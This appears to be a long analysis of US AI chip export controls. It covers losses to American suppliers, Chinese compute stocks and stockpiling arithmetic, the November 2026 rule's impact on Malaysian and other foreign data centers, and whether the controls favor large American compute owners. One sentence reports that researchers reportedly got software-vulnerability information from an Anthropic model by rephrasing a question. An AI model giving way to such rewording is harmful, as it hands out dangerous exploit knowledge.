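Unlike Nvidia, most American suppliers don't have a queue of customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), examined what happened to suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list. The researchers collected the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from three such lists and matched them with a database of business relationships. Their stock market analysis covered 156 American suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022.

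The study measured the market's reaction by comparing each supplier's return around the announcement with a prediction based on its earlier share price movements. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the average supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than predicted, a loss of $857 million in market value. Across 156 suppliers, that adds up to the study's estimate of $130 billion. The average supplier must therefore have been worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for much of the total.

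The researchers also compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after:

| Outcome | Change for affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
| Employees | down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | no significant change |
| Bank lending | smaller term loans, higher interest margins, shorter maturities |

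Over three years, affected suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers with a significant number of new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on any list than similar exporters did, and started at least 60% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared future controls or resale to listed companies. Meanwhile, the listed companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

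This is the best evidence that export controls hurt the companies that must obey them, but it may overstate the typical damage. For the yearly comparison, the researchers kept only the suppliers whose shares had reacted most strongly to the first listing and dropped the other 17, which favors cases where the controls hurt. When they included those 17, the results were similar but less precise.

The study is weaker evidence about AI chips. Its company accounts end in 2022, before the AI boom, and it covers bans on selling to particular customers. The suppliers were mostly makers of electronics and industrial machinery. The study did not measure research spending, but suppliers' capital spending held steady, which suggests they did not give up on long-term investment. A loss to companies also does not necessarily mean the country is worse off. The study cites a 2024 model by Liu, Rotemberg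 and Traiberman in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could raise American welfare.

In a November 2025 follow-up, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the losses reached investors. American mutual funds with more money in affected suppliers had more volatile returns and performed worse. No comparable study yet covers the chip rules of 2025 and 2026, when demand for AI chips was far stronger.

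### Do weaker chips keep developers on Nvidia's software?

Lutnick defended selling the H20 to China by arguing that Chinese developers would become dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free framework that works with many kinds of chips. PyTorch relies on small programs called kernels, which tell a particular chip how to carry out each operation. Programmers have spent many years writing and tuning kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA. A developer who switches to Huawei's chips needs a working replacement for every kernel their model uses.

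Moving a finished model to another company's chips is easier than moving training, because engineers can adapt the model once and then serve millions of users. Training needs more kernels, and a fault that appears after three weeks on thousands of chips can ruin the run. Dependence on Nvidia should therefore last longest in training, where its H20 chip is weakest.

Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia while they could buy its slower chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and it went back to Nvidia after failing to train R2 on Huawei's hardware. But these choices don't show that legal sales made developers dependent on Nvidia. Its chips were also better, and Chinese developers who rent or smuggle them also write code for CUDA.

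Some Chinese developers have meanwhile prepared to move away from Nvidia. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, it published important kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, a language that can target chips from several makers. Huawei and Cambricon supported the model the day it came out. In January 2026, Z.ai released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips. Both releases came after Washington had halted H20 sales to China for three months, which fits Huang's warning. But they also came after Beijing had begun pushing companies to buy Chinese chips, so the timing doesn't show how much each government's actions contributed.

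Beijing can also overrule developers who would rather stay with Nvidia, as it did by discouraging H20 purchases and holding back most of the H200s. Selling weaker chips has probably slowed the move away from CUDA, especially in training, but it has not made China dependent enough to accept whatever Washington is willing to sell.

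## Existing stocks of compute in China and in foreign data centers

Chinese developers can keep using Nvidia chips for a while without buying more. They already use hundreds of thousands of them, in their own data centers and in rented ones abroad, and a sales ban leaves all of those running. The ban immediately slows the growth of a company's compute, but its existing compute takes years to shrink.

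### The arithmetic of a ban

A company's compute stock is the chips it has, and its compute flow is the chips it adds each year. The two are related as follows:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − loss rate) + purchases

The loss rate covers chips that break and chips that owners retire because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Suppose two companies each start with 100 units of compute. The first loses 20% of its stock a year, and a ban stops it from buying more. The second buys enough to double its stock every year.

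| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned company | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 |
| Growing company | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Banned company's stock as a share of the other's | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6% |

A year into the ban, the first company still has four-fifths of its compute, and the loss may not be noticeable in its new models. Two years later, it has a sixteenth as much compute as its rival. Most of that gap comes from the rival's growth, because the company would have an eighth as much even if it had lost no chips.

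The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the stocks after three years.

| Assumption | Banned company | Growing company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 51 | 800 | 16 times |
| Banned company loses 10% a year | 73 | 800 | 11 times |
| Banned company loses 40% a year | 22 | 800 | 37 times |
| Banned company still gets 20 units a year | 100 | 800 | 8 times |
| Banned company doubled its stock just before the ban | 102 | 800 | 8 times |
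| Rival grows 3.3-fold a year, like world compute | 51 | 3,594 | 70 times |

Stockpiling buys time, but how much depends on what the company needs the chips for. If it multiplies its stock by k before the ban and then loses a share d each year, its stock falls back to the original size after

ln k ÷ −ln(1 − d) years

For a company that doubles its stock and loses 20% a year, that is 3.1 years. Measured against a rival that multiplies its stock by g every year, the same stockpile delays the decline by only

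ln k ÷ ln(g ÷ (1 − d)) years

This comes to nine months if the rival's compute doubles every year, and six months if it grows 3.3-fold a year. A weapons laboratory with a fixed amount of work to do therefore gets three years out of a doubled stock, while a company trying to keep up with OpenAI gets less than one. Stockpiling thus undermines export controls much more when they are meant to deny military capability than when they are meant to preserve a lead.

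China as a whole has roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and its factories will add another 1.1 to 1.5 million in 2026. After losing 20% of its existing stock, it will have 2.5 to 2.9 million, so its stock is growing by about half each year even without imports. But if world compute grows 3.3-fold in 2026, China's share will fall from 10% to about 5%.

### What Chinese companies hold

None of the large Chinese AI companies publishes a count of its chips, so the figures come from analysts, leaked records and the press. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, roughly as many as Meta. But those orders included H20s, and 230,000 H20s are only as fast at arithmetic as about 34,000 H100s. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that American companies had legally shipped China over a million slower chips, such as the H20 and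 AMD's MI308.

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s by 2021, before the controls began. SemiAnalysis later guessed that the two companies together had about 50,000 chips of the H100 generation, most of them H20s. If so, DeepSeek has much less compute than one would expect from its well-known models.

More is known about what these companies rent abroad. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. These chips have the computing power of 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, about 5% of China's national stock, and could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about half a year. ByteDance also rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland from Nscale, a London company.

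Alibaba relied on Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the smuggling investigation. Megaspeed's internal records show $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026). The records also list $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That is nearly three times the value of Megaspeed's known imports. Some contracts may never have led to a delivery, and a total that includes both purchases and sales could count the same server twice.

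| Company | Bought or ordered | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 | about 36,000 B200s planned in Malaysia; others in Norway and Iceland |
| Tencent | about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 | most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka, according to the Financial Times |
| Alibaba | no public count; also designs its own chips | $3.6 billion in deposits with Megaspeed |
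| DeepSeek | perhaps 50,000, including High-Flyer's | no public count |

### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies have tried to buy ahead of each new rule, with mixed success. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they expected tighter controls. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for chips due in 2024. BIS announced the tighter rule that October and gave sellers 30 days before it took effect. Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to its data center chips, which stopped most of the 2024 deliveries.

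Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information, but Nvidia shipped only $4.6 billion worth that quarter. In April, a letter from the US government restricted further sales. Nvidia's suppliers in Taiwan need months to fill a large order, so chips ordered ahead of a ban may not arrive in time. Buying ahead worked much better for high-bandwidth memory, because BIS didn't restrict it until two years after it first restricted advanced AI chips.

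### How long the chips last

Tencent has said the most about how long its stock will last. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2023 that the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. In May 2025, after the H20 restriction, he said it still had enough for a few more. But in November 2025 Tencent lowered its investment forecast for the year because it could not get enough AI chips.

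These statements are compatible, because a developer can always train another generation if it accepts a smaller model or a longer wait. On 100,000 H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's takes 146 days. If the largest runs grow 3.3-fold in a year, a run of the new size takes 16 months on the same chips. Lau also had a reason to reassure shareholders, and he was speaking mainly about training, whereas serving customers takes more chips as the product grows.

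Chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on some 16,000 H100s, faulty chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost about 8% of its chips a year, but many faults need only a restart or a repair. American cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, which is close to the 20% a year in the example above. That schedule mostly reflects the arrival of better chips, and a company that cannot buy them keeps its old ones. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 that even chips three to five years old were running at full capacity.

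A ban therefore lowers the rate at which affected companies lose chips. It also encourages a repair trade. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small firms in China that repaired restricted Nvidia chips for roughly a tenth of the price of a new chip. One of them repaired up to 500 a month.

### Scarcity, repair and resale

A chip is worth what it can earn over the rest of its life. A chip that earns $2 an hour after costs, is rented out 80% of the time and lasts four more years will earn about $56,000. If a ban on new chips raises rents enough for it to earn $3 an hour after costs, it will earn about $84,000, a windfall of about $28,000 for its owner. In China, those gains go to large companies that bought early, and startups pay the higher rents.

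Prices rose even before the November 2026 rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that racks of B300s were selling for $2.8 million on the black market. Nvidia had also begun requiring its cloud partners to meet a 51% non-Chinese quota. If the quota applied to compute, a data center with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese tenants, more than six times what the new rule allows without a license.

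US law treats existing chips in China according to how they got there. The 2022 rule left open a license exception for replacement parts, which lets a seller swap a broken part for a similar one in a machine it exported legally, but not upgrade the machine. The exception doesn't cover smuggled chips. Under General Prohibition Ten, anyone who knows that an item was exported illegally may not sell, finance, store, use or service it. A legal owner in China also needs a US license to resell a controlled chip to someone else in the country. The US government has no investigators in China to enforce these rules, so they mostly deprive Chinese owners of Nvidia's repair service.

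American rules affect chips already installed in foreign data centers much more than those already in China. A B200 in Johor may lose value if its owner can no longer rent it to the intended tenant, whereas scarcity raises the value of one in Shanghai.

### The deadline of February 17, 2027

Data centers that were already over the November 2026 rule's limit for Chinese tenants have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that operators who want to continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

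Operators have 90 days to obtain the license, not just to apply for it. A 1995 executive order allows the agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the deadline passes.

The penalty is also unusual because it applies to the operator's future chip purchases. A company that plans to expand every year cannot risk losing those, but one with a full data center, aging H100s and two years left on a Chinese tenant's contract may decide that it needs nothing more from Nvidia. BIS also threatens to put evaders on the Entity List, which would be a harsher penalty for such a company.

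Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day savings clause that lets shipments already in transit when the rule came out arrive under the old rules if they meet certain conditions. The clause does not cover servers that a customer has ordered but Dell has not yet shipped.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the rule, BIS also took a position on the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese tenants. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable". If the owners' rentals were legal all along, the 90 days are a short notice period for ending a lawful business, but they look more like an amnesty if some rentals were illegal. In that case, General Prohibition Ten could also apply to the banks that financed the chips.

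The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, which put cloud computing outside the export regulations, are good evidence for the owners' position. Nvidia also said that ByteDance's Malaysian plan was legal, and BIS accepted it "at least for now", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

BIS could, however, base an argument on the wording of the older controls, which required a license to export chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. A cloud company that buys chips and then looks for customers is clearly buying for itself. It is less clear whom the cloud company is buying for when an Alibaba unit has paid large deposits before the chips arrive. BIS could argue that some customers were in effect buying the hardware through the cloud company. The 2009 opinion about selling computing power would not settle such a case.

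The assurance that BIS gave "bona fide" operators in May 2026 offers chip owners only limited protection. It covered the use, storage, disposal and servicing of chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026), which closely matches the list in General Prohibition Ten. It temporarily removed the risk that the May guidance had created for anyone running chips sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a license. But it covered only the effects of that guidance on operators who otherwise followed the regulations, and it did not promise that renting would stay legal.

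Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers read the May guidance as a clarification of existing limits. If so, operators who bought chips on behalf of Chinese subsidiaries in the year before the guidance had misread the law, whereas a new restriction would have left those purchases lawful.

### Losses since November

On November 17, the day after BIS released the rule, shares in MN Holdings, which builds infrastructure for Malaysian data centers, fell by as much as 19.35%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

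Server makers stopped deliveries to Southeast Asia, and the trouble then spread to data center owners and lenders. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. The two problems are connected because the loans are secured by the chips and the tenants' contracts, and the rule has made both less certain.

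The new license requirement for Malaysia makes the chips harder to sell than they would have been a month earlier. An operator in Johor needs a license even to sell to a Malaysian company nearby. It can avoid the requirement by selling to a company with an American parent or by shipping the chips to a country such as Japan.

No reliable total exists for the business that foreign data centers have lost. Nanos and colleagues give their $11 billion estimate directly after the reports of halted orders and frozen loans, but it measures the value of hardware that crossed borders. That makes it a poor guide to the value of canceled cloud contracts, since a server can keep its value after losing its tenant and a contract can be worth more than the hardware behind it.

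Bloomberg reported that Nscale must apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ByteDance once provided 73% of Nscale's revenue. Nscale is preparing to list its shares in New York at a value of about $35 billion. Its chips are in cold countries with cheap electricity, far from any suspected smuggling route, so its case is a good test of how BIS will treat an ordinary company that rents out chips.

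In Malaysia, data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of all approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, about $31 billion. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, who says that investors have not fled but that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

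That second estimate probably overstates the damage. The same man explained that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, even though they may pay a penalty for what they don't use, so some of the lost capacity might never have been built anyway. Demand for AI chips also exceeds supply almost everywhere, so an operator that loses ByteDance can often find another tenant after a few idle months, perhaps at a lower rent. An operator with a half-finished building, no chips and no loan is worse off.

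Megaspeed's landlords had even less time, because about a week after the rule came out, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data centers not to host or provide services to them. On December 3, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne, a large operator, had dropped its tenant Speedmatrix, one of the seven blacklisted companies.

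### Should a state reach chips already in place?

Foreign operators have a strong argument that they relied on the U.S. government's position. They read two official opinions, bought chips with Washington's knowledge and borrowed against contracts that run for years. American courts take such arguments seriously. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the government from ending DACA, a program for young immigrants, partly because officials had not considered how people had come to depend on it. But export control decisions are largely exempt from this kind of review, so the operators will have to make their case in public comments and license applications.

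A 2009 opinion about cloud computing was a weak basis for a $2.5 billion cluster in 2026, after the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act. Operators who signed Chinese tenants after that vote knew the risk and could have asked for higher rent or a clause ending the contract if the law changed. Those who signed in 2023 have a stronger complaint, because the House had not yet passed the bill.

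Fairness also depends on who bears the losses. ByteDance loses some computing power, but the data center owners in Malaysia or Norway that rent to it must still repay their debts, though they broke no rule. Meanwhile, the H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought legally keep running in China, as do smuggled chips, because the United States cannot enforce the rule there. The rule therefore most burdens owners who kept their chips where the United States could enforce its laws.

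Restricting existing rentals matters mainly for the next year or two. Suppose BIS had let every existing rental continue and blocked only new ones. If the rented chips wore out at 20% a year while world compute grew 3.3-fold annually, their share of world compute would fall to 24% of its present level after one year and 6% after two. Two years is a short time for a policy meant to last decades, but Chinese models are only three to eight months behind, and people who expect dangerous AI very soon will think the next year matters most.

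If every new rule exempted chips already in place, each rumor of a rule would also set off a rush to sign contracts, much like the orders of 2023 and 2025. But when rules do cover existing chips, foreign buyers learn that they can lose permission to use an American chip after paying for it. Now that the United States has begun to cut off access to chips abroad, Chinese developers have a strong reason to prefer chips in China, even slower ones.

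City governments face a similar problem when they rezone a street with a factory on it, and many give the owner a fixed number of years to earn back the investment before requiring it to leave. BIS could do the same, because it reviews these applications case by case. It could license an existing tenant to keep using its current chips until its contract ends, and refuse any additions. This would weaken the policy in its first year, when its effect is largest, but it would spare landlords who followed the rules. If the license covered only contracts signed before a date well in the past, no one would gain from a last-minute rush to sign new ones.

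## Do the controls favor large American owners of compute?

Data center owners in Malaysia lost tenants and loans because of the November 2026 rule, but the rule does not limit what American companies can buy and use at home. It also exempts American companies from a license requirement that their local competitors in five countries now face. The controls may therefore help the companies that already own most of the world's AI chips, whether or not officials intended that.

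### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so Epoch AI also estimates how much each leading developer owns or rents for its own AI work. The table gives both estimates for the end of 2025 in millions of H100 equivalents. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's ownership figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

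| Company | Owned | Used for its own AI models (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.6 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | about 2.25 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.6) |
| Oracle | just over 1 | no estimate |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | about 0.55 in its two main sites | 0.6 (0.55 to 0.7) |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.2) |
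| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) |

The two columns overlap, because a chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents appears in both.

To estimate who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first uses each maker's revenue and average prices to work out how many chips it sold. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. The totals include chips not yet installed, perhaps a fifth of all those sold.

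The estimates of use rely on more varied evidence, described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that figure into a number of chips. For Anthropic, Epoch relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo that estimated its competitor's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google DeepMind's range is wide because Google says only that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business.

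These figures are a year old, and the developers have grown quickly since. Epoch expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to roughly quadruple in 2026, to about 7 million and 5 million H100 equivalents. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

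### How a control could help them

The claim that export controls protect these companies has four premises:

1. The supply of AI chips is limited.
2. Foreign buyers compete with American ones for it.
3. The controls remove some of the foreign buyers.
4. The largest American owners gain the most from their absence.

Economists call part of this "raising rivals' costs". In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit this way even if its own costs go up too. Suppose a rule adds $1.00 to a small company's cost per unit and $0.20 to a large one's, and the market price rises by $0.50. The large company makes $0.30 more on every unit and the small one $0.50 less. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company claimed that the miners' union and large mine owners had agreed on high wages for the whole industry to hurt small mines, which used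 more labor and fewer machines.

Chip controls can help an American AI company even more. They raise costs for its Chinese rivals, who have to use slower chips or pay smugglers up to twice the normal price, and may lower the American company's costs by removing competing bids for chips.

Suppose Nvidia can make 10 million chips a year. If chips were free, large American owners would want 12 million, smaller buyers outside China 4 million and Chinese buyers 4 million. Demand falls steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at $80,000. At a price of p thousand dollars, each group therefore wants its maximum multiplied by (1 − p/80), and an auction sets the price at which total demand equals supply:

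With Chinese bidders: 20 × (1 − p/80) = 10, so p = 40

Without them: 16 × (1 − p/80) = 10, so p = 30

The table also covers a chipmaker that charges $30,000 regardless of demand and lets customers queue. Quantities are in millions of chips.

| How Nvidia sells the chips | Price | Large American owners | Smaller buyers | Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, Chinese buyers allowed | $40,000 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
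| Fixed price, same share of every order filled | $30,000 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed price, largest customers first | $30,000 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Any of these, Chinese buyers banned | $30,000 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

In the auction, a ban gives both remaining groups 25% more chips at a lower price. The large owners gain three times as many chips as the smaller buyers, but only because they already bought three times as many. Nvidia bears the cost, as its revenue falls from $400 billion to $300 billion. If Nvidia instead charges a fixed price and serves its largest customers first, the ban gives the large owners no extra chips and doubles what the smaller buyers get. The fourth premise therefore depends on how a chipmaker allocates chips among its customers, which outsiders can't see.

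### How large the effect has been

The first premise has been true throughout the AI boom. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. But supply is limited only in the short run. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If Chinese orders would have persuaded TSMC and the memory makers to expand sooner, the controls have also kept some chips from being made, and American buyers have gained less than the example suggests.

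The second and third premises also hold, though Beijing itself has turned away some Chinese buyers. If China's share of Nvidia's revenue had not fallen in fiscal 2026, Chinese customers would have spent about $27 billion more on Nvidia's products.

That is small compared with what the largest American owners spend. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five biggest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June 2026 quarter, 87% more than a year earlier. That implies they spent about $97 billion in the June 2025 quarter, or $388 billion at an annual rate. Buying every chip that the missing Chinese customers would have taken would have used about 7% of that annual spending. Only 26.8 cents of each dollar they spent in the 2026 quarter went to Nvidia. They owe their size mainly to profitable older businesses and to investors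 willing to pay for data centers, and they would be very large even without export controls.

Large companies also benefit in different ways depending on what they sell. If a ban on Chinese buyers makes chips cheaper outside China, it also lowers the rent that owners can charge for chips they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from that because they rent nearly all their computing power, while Amazon would pay less for new chips but earn less from renting out its existing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with Chinese models, whereas American cloud companies can earn money by running those models for their customers.

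### Trusted operators under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gave large operators the most explicit advantage. According to Hogan Lovells, it offered two kinds of trusted status to companies that met its security requirements. A company from the United States or one of the favored allies could become a universal validated end user and build data centers almost anywhere outside China and other embargoed countries, provided it notified BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. A company from any other eligible country could get only a national version, which covered one named country and had a fixed limit on chips.

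Under the universal limits, a company could keep up to 25% of its own compute outside the favored countries, and up to 7% in any one country outside that group. For Google, with 5 million H100 equivalents, 7% would have been 350,000, seven times the 50,000 that buyers without trusted status could together import into a country over three years. An American cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have placed only 1,400 in the same country, fewer than the 1,700 a year that any ordinary buyer could get under the exception for small orders, so the status would have helped it little.

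But the rule favored size more than American nationality. A large Japanese or German operator could also have qualified, and unlike an American company, it would not have had to keep half of its compute at home. The American companies that were supposed to benefit were also unhappy with the rule. An Oracle executive attacked it before it came out, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to relax the country limits. They evidently thought they would lose more from the limits than they would gain from weaker competitors. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can check whether they were right.

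### American companies in Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The November 2026 rule uses a simpler test. Its new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. Suppose Microsoft, a Japanese cloud company and a Malaysian one each order 1,000 B300s for Johor. The seller can ship to Microsoft at once but has to wait for a license for the other two. The rule therefore favors American companies even over those of close allies, whereas Biden's rule would have treated a Japanese company with trusted status nearly the same as Microsoft.

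A ten-person American startup qualifies for the exclusion on the same terms as Microsoft, though few startups have data centers in Johor. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion applies to the five countries where BIS added a requirement because of diversion. American companies get no such exclusion in the Gulf, where a seller needs a license for any buyer.

In the Gulf, American companies got their advantage through negotiation. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, built by the Emirati company G42. Reuters reported preliminary terms under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 100,000, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the other 400,000 for their data centers there. The first large project on the campus, Stargate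 UAE, involves OpenAI and Oracle.

Neither a French cloud company nor a small American one had a comparable quota. Washington had a security reason for the split, because it can inspect and punish an American operator more easily than an Emirati one. That reason would also justify giving chips to any American operator with good security, however small. Yet the deals also help create new competitors to American cloud companies in the region. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

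### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Congress considered giving American buyers priority by law. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) explains. It divided Nvidia from its biggest customers:

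| For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nvidia |
| Amazon | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Anthropic | |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group | |

Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) describes the positions of Microsoft, the advocacy group and the two opponents. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favored a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a license. This would have made it easier for a large cloud company to equip its data centers abroad. Nvidia, which had spent $3.5 million on lobbying that year, warned that the bill would distort the world market and could lead to tighter controls.

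Nvidia also argued that there was no evidence American buyers were failing to get the best chips on time. Tom's Hardware called this technically true, because Chinese buyers could get only cut-down versions. But a cut-down H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100, so filling a Chinese order can still delay an American one. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* raises an objection that is harder to answer. The bill covered older chips and chips made for foreign markets, which few American customers wanted, so a right of first refusal on them would have slowed exports without supplying anyone in the United States.

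The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill. The House version did not include it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* counted this as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. The loss was short-lived because BIS included its own protections for American customers in its rule on H200 sales the next month.

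The lobbying is good evidence that the large buyers expected to benefit from priority over Chinese buyers. It doesn't show that they wrote the policy, because negotiators dropped the measure despite the buyers' support. Anthropic had also argued publicly for controls on security grounds. Technology companies don't support every restriction, either. In July 2026, when three newer chip bills were in the Senate's defense bill, an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described significant industry opposition to all three.

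### What the controls cost the large owners

American cloud companies lose customers too. An American company renting out compute in Johor may have to turn away ByteDance, just as a Malaysian one does. For now it can usually find another customer, but a Chinese customer that moves its work to Huawei's chips may never come back.

The customer checks that the November 2026 rule requires of data centers also cost money, and much of that cost is the same for a company of any size. If lawyers and screening software cost $2 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a cloud company with $20 million in revenue and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. Here the controls do raise costs for the large companies' rivals, many of which are American.

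Foreign governments may hurt the large companies more in the long run. When Washington shows that it can cut off access to American chips, other countries have more reason to want computing that it can't cut off. An analyst quoted by Network World said Denmark and others were looking to move their work away from American providers, particularly Microsoft and Google. Export controls are one of several reasons for that, and most governments still lack a good alternative.

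The government can also use the same powers against American AI companies. It imposed an export control on Anthropic's models in June 2026, reportedly after Amazon researchers found they could get information about software vulnerabilities from one of them by rephrasing a question. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move to homegrown models as a result, though it said Europe had no real alternative to the American ones.

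### Foreign rivals and smaller American ones

There is strong evidence that the controls give large American owners of compute an advantage over foreign companies. Chinese developers have fewer and slower chips than they would otherwise buy, and cloud companies in Malaysia need licenses that American ones don't. Supporters of the controls see this advantage as part of the purpose, since they want American AI companies to stay ahead.

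It is much harder to show that the controls give large owners an advantage over smaller American companies. When the rules exclude a Chinese bidder, an American startup can buy the chip too. Its problem is that other Americans outbid it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the tight supply and higher rents of early 2026. Even Anthropic worries about depending on larger companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's stock market filing named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers that also compete with it and could put their own needs first. To depend on them less, Anthropic had committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure and had begun leasing data centers itself. A startup can't do that, and lifting every export control wouldn't change this.

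The controls disadvantage small American companies mainly through compliance costs, trusted status and negotiated deals like the one in Abu Dhabi. BIS could reduce the first two disadvantages by offering small operators a standard screening service and by setting allowances for trusted companies in numbers of chips instead of percentages.

### No limit at home

Export rules do not restrict how much compute an American company can gather in the United States or what it trains there. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used around 2,300 times as much compute as a foreign data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much compute American companies could keep abroad, set no maximum at home.

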